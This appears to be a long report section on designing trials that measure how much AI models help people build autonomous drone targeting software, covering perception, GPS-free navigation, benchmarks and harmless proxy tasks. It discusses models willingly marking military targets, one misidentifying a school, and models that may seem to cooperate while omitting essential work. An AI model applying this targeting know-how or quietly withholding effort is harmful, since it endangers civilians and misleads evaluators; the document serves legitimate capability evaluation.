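When Andon Labs presented Drone-Bench, a reader objected that the task sequence seemed overstructured. A person looking for somebody in a room starts searching right away, avoids obstacles, and builds up a picture of the room while moving, without mapping it first.

Andon Labs replied that the alternative was to let the AI model choose each movement, such as going forward three meters or turning 25 degrees. It had found that models were very bad at this and that it made the drone far too slow to follow anyone.

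Part of that reply is already out of date. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra can specify exact positions for a robot's gripper and was briefly the top-rated model on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robotics. But it still has to pause for seconds at a time before its next movement, so the point about speed still holds.

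The reply also leaves out a third possibility, which is that a model could write software that explores and maps at the same time, rather than steer the drone itself. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin professor demonstrates AI-powered drone that follows person through dense forest* describes such a drone, demonstrated by Aniket Bera of Purdue University. It follows a person between trees without satellite positioning or a map made beforehand, and computes on board. When a tree hides the person, the software estimates where they are likely to go. The evidence is a 44-second video, and Bera acknowledged that the project used several open-source tools, so the demonstration proves little about reliability or what a beginner could build. It does suggest that a drone can follow someone without a finished map.

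Andon Labs' sequence is still a sensible way to build a repeatable test, because each program has a clear job and the evaluator can see which one failed. But a low score on Reconstruct shows only that a model struggles with one way of reaching the goal, and a builder might use another or obtain a floor plan. In an uplift trial, the assessor should therefore count any software that completes the mission as a success, even if it never produces a map, and use the task scores to see where the other teams failed.

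## Testing perception, navigation without GPS, and integration

Perception, navigation without satellites and integration are where an AI model could add most, and each needs its own kind of test.

### Perception

A perception program can miss a target that is there or report one that isn't. Two ratios capture these errors:

recall = targets found ÷ targets present

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

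An assessor needs to measure both precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of targets flagged), because a program that flags every car in a car park has perfect recall but is useless. Precision depends on the number of lookalikes. Suppose a drone has to find one marked car among 200, and its program flags the marked car 95% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. It will wrongly flag about four cars on average, so only about one flag in five will be right. In a test with ten cars, about five flags in six would be right. Test scenes should therefore contain roughly as many lookalikes as the mission would.

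People usually establish the correct answers by drawing a box around each target in the images. The tester then divides the area that the program's box shares with the hand-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect match scores 1. People overlook small or half-hidden objects, so at least two should label each image independently. A simulator records exactly where every object is, but its images are usually cleaner than a real camera's.

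If the drone has to follow something, the program must also stay with the same object. If a tractor passes behind a barn halfway through a video and the program then follows a different tractor, a score that counts boxes around any tractor would be near 100%, while one that counts only the right tractor would be near 50%. A good test hides the target for set lengths of time among near-identical objects and records how often the program picks up the right one again and how long that takes. DroneCATS, the benchmark in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, includes lookalikes such as cars that differ only in their license plates.

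Models can score much lower in unfamiliar places. In *FlySearch*, Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues (2025) trained a small AI model to search for objects from a simulated drone, using only forest scenes. It then succeeded in 57% of searches in the forest and 27% in a city. Its city score had been only 1.5% before the training, so some of what it learned carried over. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap between forest and city, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, also did worse in the city. An assessor who tested the small model only in the forest would have missed that its success rate was about half as high in the city.

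Weather and light need the same treatment. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected real drone images of different terrains and events in bright, dim and dark conditions for *BEDI*, and added moving tasks in simulation. An assessor should report results for each condition separately, because a program that fails at dusk can still have a high average score if most of the images are sunny. For a held-out test, the scored images should also come from places that participants never saw during development. Neighboring video frames are almost identical, so randomly dividing one video between development and scoring would partly test memory.

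Finally, the program has to be fast enough on a computer the drone can carry. Testers should time it from when the camera takes the picture until the result is ready, with the drone's other programs running. At 10 meters per second, the drone flies five meters during a half-second delay. Speed on a developer's machine is a poor guide to speed on the drone. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on a Mac and on a small robotics board, and the models took 12 to 17 times as long on the board. Those models were answering written questions, so an image program might slow down by a different factor.

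### Navigation without satellites

Without a satellite signal, a position estimate from cameras and motion sensors drifts. A common measure of this drift, which *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) uses, is

drift = final position error ÷ distance flown

A drift of 2% over 1 km is 20 meters, which might be accurate enough to get back to a field but not to fly through a gate.

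The final error can be small by luck. Suppose a drone flies 500 meters out and 500 meters back, and its software overestimates every distance by 10%. The estimate is 50 meters wrong at the turning point, but the same overestimate on the way back cancels the error, so the drone finishes with almost no measured drift. Testers therefore also report the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over the whole flight. The largest error is also worth reporting, because a single large error can end a flight. *Onboard UAV State Estimation for Fast Flights Without External Localization Systems* (2026), which describes software from a drone-racing final, gives the average, maximum and spread of the errors.

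An outage test is closer to what happens when a drone loses its signal in flight. The tester lets the software use satellite positions at first, then withholds them for 30, 60 or 120 seconds and records the error at the end. At 10 meters per second, a drone covers 600 meters in a minute, so drift of 2% of the distance would put it 12 meters off. A separate receiver on the aircraft can record the true position throughout, so the tester doesn't have to jam a signal, which the law restricts. False signals need a separate test, such as the one Anthropic ran in simulation, because the software has to reject a position that looks valid.

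Fast flight, darkness and plain or repetitive surfaces all make camera-based navigation harder. In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) studied a drone that drops markers or marks walls to give its camera something to recognize. In 900 simulated runs, the position estimate diverged (went badly wrong) less often with slower flight and active marking. A test that uses only slow flights over varied ground would therefore be too easy.

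#### Knowing the true position

The tester needs a reference much more accurate than the system under test. Outdoors, this is often a satellite receiver corrected by a fixed ground station. In *ForVis* (2026), a set of twelve flights in and around forests, this reference was accurate to about 2 centimeters on most of the flights in the open, but its error grew to between 1.6 and 2.8 meters under the trees. For the flights under the trees, the researchers measured by hand how far the drone ended from its starting point and compared that with the software's estimate. This is a sensible substitute, but errors along the way can cancel out, as they can in the out-and-back flight.

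Indoors, a motion-capture system can track the drone with fixed cameras. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) uses one as the reference for a 116-meter flight. The method is accurate but limits the test to a room fitted with cameras.

Some reference paths are not independent of the drone. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) computed its reference, or "true", path from the drone's own camera and motion data, combining several flights, and checked it by eye against the known positions of the race gates. If a badly calibrated camera distorted both the reference and the estimate, the two could agree and both be wrong.

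#### How a good navigation score can mislead

Researchers often shift, rotate and rescale an estimated path to fit the true one before they measure the error. *OrthoTrack* (2026) adjusts the paths of several rival systems this way but scores its own method without the adjustment. The adjustment helps in studying the shape of a path, but it can remove the error that matters on a mission. Software that places the drone 50 meters too far west throughout the flight would score perfectly after the adjustment.

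Leaving out failed flights can reverse a comparison between two navigation programs. Suppose one program gets lost on 40 of 100 flights and averages 5 meters of error on the rest, while another completes all 100 with an average error of 8 meters. The first looks better if the tester averages only the completed flights. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this by counting diverged runs separately from the accuracy of the other runs.

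An uplift trial should also score at least some flights in which the participants' software steers the drone. In their corridor flights, D'Angelo and colleagues used motion capture for flight control, while the navigation software ran alongside it and decided when to make marks. Marking reduced the position error by about 35%. But because the software's position estimate did not control the flight, a wrong estimate could not send the drone into a wall, and these flights do not show whether the drone could have steered by its own estimate.

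#### Noticing that the position is wrong

A drone can slow down, climb or land if its navigation software detects that it is lost, but it will keep flying if the software reports a wrong position with high confidence. Navigation software often gives a margin of error with its position, and a tester can check whether the true position falls inside the stated 95% region about 95% of the time. Software could pass that check by always reporting a huge region, so the tester should also score the region's size. The tester should also record the share of large errors the software flags, how quickly it flags them, and how many false alarms it raises.

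Another method is to give the software a wrong position on purpose. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a system for a challenge run by SPRIN-D, Germany's innovation agency. In one test, the software's starting position was wrong by 32 meters, and it had corrected the error by the end of the flight. During the competition, its root-mean-square error stayed below 11 meters on kilometer-scale flights, against up to 53 meters for the method without correction. The competition figures are somewhat uncertain because the area had no accurate reference.

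Navigation software may also find the correct position only briefly. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) covers seven flights around Denver, one of them several days after a snowfall. It reports separately when the software's estimate first came within 100 meters of the true position and when it came within that distance and stayed there. Only the second result is much use for navigation, because software that tries many candidate positions may find the right one by chance and then switch to a wrong one.

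### Integration

Two programs can each pass their own test but fail when used together. Suppose a drone is turning at 90 degrees per second and its camera images arrive a tenth of a second late. The recognition program finds the tractor and the navigation program gives the right heading, but the image is a tenth of a second older than the heading. The drone's estimate of the tractor's direction will be off by 9 degrees, an error of about 8 meters at a distance of 50 meters.

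An integration test should measure how long it takes a team to get from working parts to a working drone, and what share of teams get there. The time goes on several kinds of problem:

- interfaces, where one program sends data in a form that another misreads
- timing, as in the example above
- calibration, such as measuring the exact angle of the camera
- power, because computers and motors share one battery

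Participants' recollections of their hours are unreliable, so the tester should also use saved versions of the code and a short daily log.

The tester can introduce many kinds of fault deliberately and so know the correct diagnosis in advance. Each team receives the same working programs and the same harmless drone, in which the tester has planted a few faults, such as a delayed clock or a tilted camera. The tester then records how many faults each team finds and how long it takes.

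Giving every team the same parts also prevents a misleading comparison, because all teams start integration from the same point. If a trial instead measured integration only among teams whose own programs already worked, and the AI model had helped weaker teams reach that stage, the group with the model would contain more weak teams. The model could then appear to make integration worse.

A successful demonstration can also mislead, since a drone may work once because an engineer restarted a program and adjusted the camera just before takeoff. The tester should begin from a cold start with a fresh battery, repeat the flight, and count every time a person steps in.

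#### What developers report

Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, surveyed 52 drone developers in 15 countries about putting language models into drone systems. Twenty-one had started such a project, and only four of those had fully deployed it. Asked why industry and academic work differ, 29 of the 52 cited the difficulty of development and integration, and 18 cited the conflict between a model's delays and the need to react in real time. On average, the developers rated the maturity of language models at generating control logic and commands as 2.51 out of 5.

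The survey supports treating integration as a separate task, but it is weak evidence of how much time integration takes. Fewer than 7% of the people contacted replied, and they gave opinions rather than hours spent. According to the abstract, 59.6% of developers face integration challenges, but the results show that these developers had not started a project, most commonly because existing methods already met their needs. The most important limitation is that the questions concerned models that form part of a drone system. A developer who would never let a chatbot control a drone might still use one to write and debug the drone's code.

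#### Faults that appeared on real hardware

Michelson and colleagues got four specialized decision models working on a Mac, but on the small board three of them never answered a question, each for a different reason. The fourth needed several fixes. One problem was that the board had about 5 gigabytes of memory, but the graphics processor could use no more than 256 megabytes in one piece, and part of the model needed almost twice that. Comparing only the model's size with the total memory would have suggested that it fit.

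A program can behave differently on a new computer even if it transfers without errors. One ordinary language model scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but it gave different answers to 224 of 1,999 questions. The scores stayed close because the gains and losses mostly canceled out. Testers should therefore compare individual outputs as well as the average after a transfer.

DroneCATS flew four drones at once in simulation but only two in reality, because each real drone ran its own Wi-Fi network and more than two networks interfered with one another. Battery life can also limit flights. In the SPRIN-D system's tests, on flights of more than a kilometer, the battery ran out before navigation errors ended the flight. Michelson and colleagues report no energy figures for their board, and they recommend measuring how long it takes to make decisions while it is also running perception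 or navigation.

### What the aerial benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks test AI models on drone tasks. Their scores do not measure uplift, though they could easily be mistaken for it. MissionBench and DroneCATS test how well a model pilots a drone, while UAVBench tests only a model's answers to written questions.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Size of the test | Best result | For comparison |
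|---|---|---|---|---|
| MissionBench | Chooses each movement of a simulated drone | 22 models, 30 missions flown three times | 34.8% | 84.4% for people using a keyboard |
| DroneCATS, simulated | Chooses each movement | 10 models, 80 single-drone tasks flown twice | 64.4% | 0% for the weakest models |
| DroneCATS, real | Chooses each movement | 5 models, 100 single-drone flights | 55% | 45% for the best model in simulation |
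| UAVBench follow-up | Picks one of seven answers | 24 model configurations, 2,000 questions | 77.65% | 25.3% for always answering C |

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MissionBench. A model receives one instruction, such as reading a license plate or dropping a package next to a tent, and then picks a direction and distance after each new image. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. People scored 70% when they had to use the same step-by-step interface as the models, so the interface explains only part of the gap between people and models, though only two people were tested this way. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

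The missions were also easier than real ones in some respects. The simulation had no sensor noise or moving obstacles. The researchers also set the longest allowed step to a quarter of the true distance to the goal, a distance that a drone on a real mission wouldn't know.

MissionBench provides useful evidence about perception. It showed each model only the first image of some missions and asked it to box the target and estimate its distance. Box accuracy had a correlation of 0.463 with mission progress, so it would account for only about a fifth of the variation between models. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated distances most accurately but completed only 3.3% of the missions. A high perception score on still images is therefore weak evidence that a model can complete a flight.

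In DroneCATS, delay was a large part of the problem. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest overall score in simulation but took 3.5 seconds to choose each action. It tracked a visible moving target in 55% of simulated runs and in none of five real flights, where the video and radio links added further delay. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the job took 0.6 seconds and did best in the real flights. With only five real flights for each model and task, the exact percentages mean little, but delay readily explains why the slow models had trouble with moving targets.

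*UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) contains 50,000 flight scenarios generated by language models and as many multiple-choice questions on subjects such as navigation, energy and ethics. It involves no flying. In one question, a drone is searching near an airport in a strong crosswind with poor satellite reception, and the model has to choose the drone's next action. The text gives the altitude and battery level, which a real drone would have to measure. Some wrong answers break a height limit given in the question, so a model can rule them out without knowing much about flying.

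Michelson and colleagues tested models on the 2,000 questions that the benchmark's creators had validated. Their best model, which was small enough to run on a Mac, scored slightly above the published result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model. They caution that the answer marked correct isn't necessarily safe in a real flight. One model scored 95% on one type of question and 47% on another, so an average score can hide weak spots.

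None of these benchmarks compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, and a model's skill as a pilot can differ sharply from its skill as an engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 failed almost every MissionBench mission but completed all three of the control and robotics challenges in Josh Holder's DroneBench, described earlier. Someone who judged its value to a builder by its flying would badly underestimate it. A high UAVBench score could lead someone to overestimate a model's value to a builder, because choosing a sensible altitude from a list doesn't require writing any software.

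An uplift trial could still use the same kinds of missions. The tester would run software that teams had written with and without an AI model's help on the same simulated inspections and deliveries, rather than letting the model choose each movement. The missions would have to be new, because participants could practice on public ones. The trial would also need to add sensor noise and drift, since navigation would be too easy with the simulator's perfect sensor data.

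## Choosing harmless tasks to stand in for targeting

Civilian researchers can't ask volunteers to build a drone that attacks people, but they can ask for one that follows a remote-controlled car and try to learn something about targeting from the result. Building that drone is a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because it needs much the same skills as the dangerous one. A good proxy is hard for the same reasons as the real task, and an AI model helps about as much with both.

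### What a proxy must share with the real task

The success rates on the proxy and the real task don't have to match, because uplift is the difference between the rates with and without the model. But an easy proxy can understate uplift even while it overstates ability. Suppose 95% of teams with the model and 85% of teams without it finish the proxy, but only 50% and 10% would finish the real task. The proxy then shows 10 points of uplift when the true figure is 40.

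Finding a printed marker, such as a square black-and-white code, is probably too easy to stand in for targeting, because free software already does it. Finding a toy car, which has no such marker, would require teams to adapt more general software, as they would for a real target.

The proxy should also keep the conditions that make targeting difficult, such as those in Anthropic's simulations. In one simulation, models wrote software to guide a drone to a vehicle that had been identified for them in the first image. Claude Opus 5, the best of the five models, succeeded on 80% of launches when the vehicle was parked and easy to see, and on 47% when it was moving. Roadside clutter and changes of speed reduced that to 30%, and low contrast to 8%. No model succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. A proxy with a bright, stationary target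 would have missed nearly all of these difficulties. The simulation may exaggerate the effect of contrast, though, since Anthropic notes that a vehicle is easier to hide in simple computer graphics than in reality.

An easy target can also hide differences between models. In a second simulation, the drone had to release a weight over a target. When the target was stationary and marked with a bullseye, all five models got within five meters on at least 83% of flights. When it was moving and unmarked, the best model got that close on 77% of flights, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed on most of them. These results don't separate the effect of the motion from that of the missing bullseye, so it is unclear which mattered more.

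### Comparing five candidates

The table compares five harmless tasks. All of them leave out the effects of a weapon and the judgment about whether something is a lawful target.

| Task | Motion | Clutter | Low contrast | Time pressure | Opponent who hides or deceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a printed marker | No | Optional | Rarely, since markers are made to stand out | Only a time limit | No |
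| Follow a small rover | Yes | Yes | Yes, with dull paint | Yes | Partly, with screens and lookalikes |
| Follow a consenting person | Yes | Yes | Depends on clothing | Yes, at walking speed | Partly, if the person plays along |
| Land on a moving platform | Yes | Little | Rarely | Yes, mostly near the end | No |
| Inspect objects along a course | Little | Yes | Yes | Only a time limit | No |

Following a rover is probably the best single choice. It keeps most of the difficulties of targeting, and testers can program the rover to drive exactly the same route for every team. If the drone follows a person instead, the route will vary between trials, and the drone has to fly slowly and keep its distance for safety. Following a person was also among the tasks that models did best in Anthropic and Andon Labs' Project Pilot, so it may not distinguish well between the newest models.

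Landing on a moving platform is a useful addition because the drone has to reach the right place at the right moment, though having to touch down gently makes it harder than the real task in one respect. Inspection tests whether the software can pick out small details, but the objects don't move. A sponsor with money for two tasks could use the rover and the inspection course, which have fairly different weaknesses. Any of these tasks can still raise legal problems, because export rules can apply to the software whatever the drone is following.

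Harmless stand-in tasks leave out weapon effects, which matter little in a study of autonomy software. They also leave out legal judgment, which matters a great deal for an army that intends to obey the law but hardly at all for a lone attacker who doesn't care whom the drone hits. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that a model with acceptable results on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently when military staff have to judge thousands of its outputs under pressure. A team's success with a rover is therefore poor evidence that an army could use similar software lawfully.

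Harmless tasks lack an opponent, which is a problem for every builder. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (June 2026) described Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes, which their crews hoped would confuse the vision software on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, who works at the laboratory, explained that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images the software learned from. He expected any one paint job to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the software.

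Testers can imitate this by repainting the rover after the teams have submitted their programs. They would score each program unchanged, give the team a day to adapt it, and score it again. The second score could matter more for uplift, since an AI model may be most useful to a team that has to change its software quickly.

### NIST's test lanes for small drones

An assessor can use existing tests for an inspection course. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed standard tests for the small drones that police and rescue teams fly. The tests require little more than plastic buckets, wooden stands and a measuring tape. NIST validated 20 of them with more than 120 participants at an event in Perry, Georgia, in October 2021.

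NIST's *Emergency Response Robots Project Report* (2021) describes the basic lane as a launch platform and four stands in a straight line. Each stand holds five buckets, one pointing straight up and four tilted at 45 degrees in different directions. The lane comes in several sizes with the same proportions. If the stands are 3 meters apart, the lane is 30 meters long and the drone flies at heights of 3, 6 and 15 meters. Testers use the same equipment for five flight patterns, including orbits and spirals.

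A green ring inside each bucket is fully visible only when the drone's camera lines up with the bucket. For each alignment, the pilot takes one picture, which earns 5 points for a complete ring, 1 for a partial ring and 0 for none. The maximum score for 20 alignments is 100. In a harder version, the pilot zooms in on a set of progressively smaller rings, each with a gap, like those on an eye chart, and reports which way the gaps point. Each of the 20 targets has five gaps, and each correct answer earns a point, so the maximum is again 100.

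Other lanes bring the drone closer to obstacles, to within 2 or 3 meters of a wall or about 1 meter in a confined space. The confined lane can also be dark and lack satellite signals. *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) gives test methods and results from work for the US Army on small drones in dense urban environments.

#### Who or what earns the points

A score measures the pilot and the aircraft together. A steady hover may come from a skilled pilot or a good autopilot, and a high reading score may come only from an expensive camera. The institute's summary of the Perry event, *2021.10 UTAC Conference, Guardian Centers, Perry, GA*, therefore treats scores as a direct comparison of pilots only if the aircraft and time limits were similar. It also recommends comparing a pilot with an expert on the same drone. If the expert scores 95 and a trainee scores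 60, most of the difference is probably skill. To compare two aircraft, testers can have the same experienced pilots fly both.

NIST's *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2020) claims that the tests give the same results, to a known precision, for different users and places. That is plausible because the proportions are fixed and a second person, the proctor, reads out the written procedure and confirms the score. Wind and sunlight still vary outdoors, so before an uplift trial starts, its staff should fly one unchanged program through the lane perhaps twenty times. The spread of those scores shows how large a difference between two teams could come from the weather alone.

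The same guide includes a tracking test close to what a targeting proxy needs. A winch tows a plastic flag 60 centimeters long across the drone's view at 1.3 to 2.6 meters per second. The middle 2.4 meters of the path are hidden, so the flag disappears for about one to two seconds. Over 20 passes, the tester records whether the system followed the flag, predicted its movement while it was out of sight, and found it again.

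### Scoring software instead of a pilot

The lanes would need several changes before they could measure autonomy. ASTM, the standards organization through which NIST is standardizing its methods, treats the remote operator and any autonomous features as one system in a description of the confined test, so a drone that flies itself and one with a good pilot could both score 90. In an autonomy test, nobody should touch the controls after takeoff, and the tester should record any intervention as a failure.

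The layout also has to change between development and scoring. Fixed positions are a fair test for human pilots, who still have to fly well to reach them, but a program could store the positions and fly to each one without recognizing anything. It could also store the answers, because NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* prints the correct gap directions on the score sheets. For the held-out test, the tester should move the stands, print new symbols and give the program only a description of what to look for.

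How incomplete flights are scored matters even more. Under NIST's rules, touching the equipment or crossing a boundary ends the trial, the score counts only if the pilot completed the course, and pilots should keep practicing until they complete it routinely. Counting only completed trials is sensible for training, but it would make unreliable software look better than it is, just as leaving out lost flights does for a navigation program. An autonomy test should instead report the share of all flights that the program completed, along with the points it earned on each.

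The flag test would need a moving drone. Currently, the drone hovers while the flag crosses its view along a predictable line, so a program that continues the line at constant speed may find the flag again without recognizing it. Hiding the flag for longer, having it turn behind the screen and adding a second flag of nearly the same color would make this harder. With those changes, the test would be almost the same as the rover task.

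### Estimating the gap between proxy and real task

A proxy overstates real capability when the target is easier to see than a real one would be, nobody tries to deceive the drone, or teams can rehearse on the scored course. It understates capability when the rules impose limits that a real builder would not face. Anthropic's models, for example, had no internet access and no complete solutions to build on, but a motivated builder could have both. Safety rules can also lead to understatement if they force the drone to fly slowly or abort whenever it is uncertain.

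These errors can partly cancel, so an assessor can't work out the size of the gap just by listing them. A cleared partner, such as a government laboratory with permission to do weapons work, could measure it by running both tasks under the same conditions:

gap = uplift on the real task − uplift on the proxy

The real task could stay inside a secure simulator, and the partner would need to share only the success rates. Here is an invented result with ten separate teams in each group:

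| Task | Teams with the model | Teams without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40 points |
| Real | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 50 points |

The estimated gap is 10 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −43 to 63. Forty teams of cleared engineers would be expensive, and the result would rule out only a very large mismatch between the proxy and the real task. Having each team do both tasks would probably narrow the interval, because strong teams tend to do well on both. Half the teams should then start with the proxy and half with the real task, because teams learn from whichever task they do first.

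To get a larger sample, the partner could run the new model and an older one as AI agents, 100 times each on both tasks. With the same success rates as in the table, the interval would shrink to about 10 ± 17 points. If a civilian trial then found 25 points of uplift on the proxy, the best guess for the real task would be 35, with a range from 18 to 52 before allowing for the civilian trial's own uncertainty. Under the example thresholds set earlier, 25 points counts as small, but that range includes both small and large uplift. The correction also assumes the gap is similar for agents and people, so the partner should check it with at least a few human teams.

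### Ability and willingness

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because it refuses. The difference matters because changing the model or the request may remove a refusal and leave the ability in place.

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) tested whether AI models would help with targeting. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave the models drone and satellite images, many of them computer-generated, and asked them to mark military targets or report whether people were visible. It found that no separate filter blocked any request and that the models' own refusals were uncommon and weak.

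The study did not set out to measure accuracy. One of its main figures is the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target, so a model that drew a box around every object would score 100%. According to *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly selected a school in Iran in 22 of 32 attempts, while OpenAI's models never did so when asked directly. This is worrying evidence about how the models behave, but it doesn't provide the precision and recall an assessor needs to judge ability.

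Changes over time show how easily willingness to mark targets could be mistaken for ability. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5 marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses and Opus 5.5 in 92%, while xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13%. If these figures measured ability, Claude would have become much better at spotting targets and Grok much worse. Vals AI instead links Claude's rise to a January 2026 revision of Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The timing fits, although the models also changed in many other ways.

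A model that is willing to help with targeting may still be too slow to use on a drone. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, Vals AI sees a more immediate risk in using models to label combat video for training smaller programs. A harmless proxy would be to have a model label rover footage and compare its labels with careful human ones.

The effect of refusals on a capability score is simple to calculate:

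measured success = (1 − share refused) × success when the model tries

A model that refuses 60% of requests and succeeds at 90% of the rest scores 36%. A model that never refuses but succeeds half the time scores 50%, so the less capable model looks better. In a long project, the effect of a refusal is less predictable, because a person may lose an hour doing the refused step by hand, whereas an agent working alone may stop completely.

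Harmless proxies reduce refusals, because a model has little reason to refuse a request to follow a toy car. Some may remain, because code for following a car resembles code for following a target, and Anthropic expects its own filters against weapons work to be imperfect for that reason. Switching off the filters doesn't remove any refusals that the model learned in training, so for a test of ability, the developer should supply a version without that training if it can. Testers should report the refusal rate separately from the success rate on the remaining requests. They should also read a sample of the failures, because a model may appear to cooperate while leaving out an essential part.

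The cleared partner needs the same precautions. A model that succeeds on 80% of proxy runs and 40% of real ones may be less capable at the real task, or it may be equally capable at both and refuse half the time when the target is military.

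## Choosing between simulation, hardware-in-the-loop tests and flight trials

A team can test its drone software by having it follow a simulated rover on a laptop or a real one across a field. The laptop test can easily be repeated a thousand times, but only the field test includes real wind, a real aircraft and a battery that runs down. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sequence of tests that starts with simulation, moves through several intermediate stages and ends with open-air flight.

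### Five ways to test the same program

In **pure simulation**, only the participants' program is real, and equations stand in for the aircraft, its autopilot, its sensors and the world. A crash costs nothing, and simple simulators are fast. A single test in a detailed simulator can take several minutes, and *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a simpler one that runs about ten times as fast.

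Pure simulation is good at exposing programs that cannot do the task even in ideal conditions, and it does so without risking damage to a drone. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained software to fly a drone through a stationary gap using its camera. The software succeeded in 98.9% of simulated flights, but in only 6.6% when the gap moved.

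**Software-in-the-loop** tests also run the real autopilot software, on an ordinary computer, so they can catch errors in how it exchanges data with the participants' program. Everything physical is still modeled, often incompletely. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) describes a system for flying without satellite signals that its developers tested only this way. Their simulation didn't fully reproduce vibration, temperature, electromagnetic interference or gusts, and they had switched off the simulated drift in the rotation sensors. A good score in such a simulation is weak evidence that the real aircraft would stay on course.

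In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the program runs on the computer that the drone will carry, while the aircraft and the world remain simulated. According to *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025), this stage reveals problems such as delays and calibration drift. A crash still damages no aircraft, but each test occupies a real circuit board and usually can't run faster than real time.

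A failure in a hardware-in-the-loop test isn't always the software's fault. Jiang and colleagues noticed delays in their own test setup, which could make good software look slow. The term "hardware-in-the-loop" also covers different arrangements. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems*, Schroder, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran their landing software on a small onboard computer but kept the autopilot on a powerful desktop machine. An assessor should therefore report exactly which parts were real.

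**Indoor flight.** The whole aircraft is real, and motion-capture cameras can record its true position. There is no wind, rain or changing sunlight. Crashes now break propellers and take up staff time, although nets and a safety line limit the damage. A drone also has little room to fly fast. One arena that Jiang and colleagues describe is 7 by 7 meters and 4 meters high.

**Outdoor flight** involves no modeling, but the result depends on the conditions that day. It also takes the most people. *The OODA Loop of Cloudlet-based Autonomous Drones* (Bala, Chanana and colleagues, 2024) describes outdoor obstacle tests in which a pilot stood ready to take control, a spotter followed the drone and a third person timed it. The assessor may also need flight permissions and has to wait for suitable weather.

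A more realistic test isn't necessarily harder. Jiang and colleagues report that a drone landed within about 5 cm of a marker in a warehouse. Schroder and colleagues, an overlapping team that used the same frame and onboard computer, report an average error of 25 cm in simulation and 60 cm in real-world flights. The simulations included bad weather and false markers, which probably made them harder than the warehouse test. Comparing results from different stages therefore requires comparing the test conditions too.

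### Technology readiness levels

NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is. They run from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. An assessor can use them to grade evidence by the level that a success in each test could support.

| Test | Highest level | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|
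| Pure simulation | 3: proof of concept | The method works in principle |
| Software-in-the-loop | 3: proof of concept | The program works with a real autopilot |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | 4: parts work together in a laboratory | The program runs fast enough on the onboard computer |
| Indoor flight | 5: parts work in relevant conditions | The program can control a real drone in calm air |
| Outdoor flight | 6 or 7: a prototype works in relevant or operational conditions | The drone can do the task in conditions like those tested |

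This mapping is a judgment that depends on the mission. If the drone must follow someone around an office, a flight in a real office could support level 6, because the office is the relevant environment.

The levels describe how realistic a test was, not how often the drone succeeded. One lucky outdoor flight could earn a 6, while a program that succeeded in 990 of 1,000 simulations would stay at 3. An assessor should therefore report the level together with how many attempts succeeded, as in "level 6, 8 of 10 flights". Because the levels rate the drone rather than the people who built it, an uplift trial would compare how many teams reach each level with and without the AI model.

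### How much performance drops in flight

Several recent studies tested the same software in simulation and on a real drone. Bianco and colleagues retrained their software for the moving gap. In *GRaD-Nav++* (2025), a drone followed spoken-style instructions, such as to pass a gate on the right and then stop over a monitor. *AirNav* (2026) tested longer written directions. The table gives the results for the main version of each program.

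| Task | In simulation | In flight | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly through a moving gap | 99.3% of 1,000 runs | 8 of 10 (80%) | Bianco and colleagues |
| Pass a gate and approach an object, practiced instructions | 20 of 24 (83%) | 16 of 24 (67%) | *GRaD-Nav++* |
| The same, new instructions | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | *GRaD-Nav++* |
| Follow written directions | 51.8% | 53 of 200 (26.5%) | *AirNav* |
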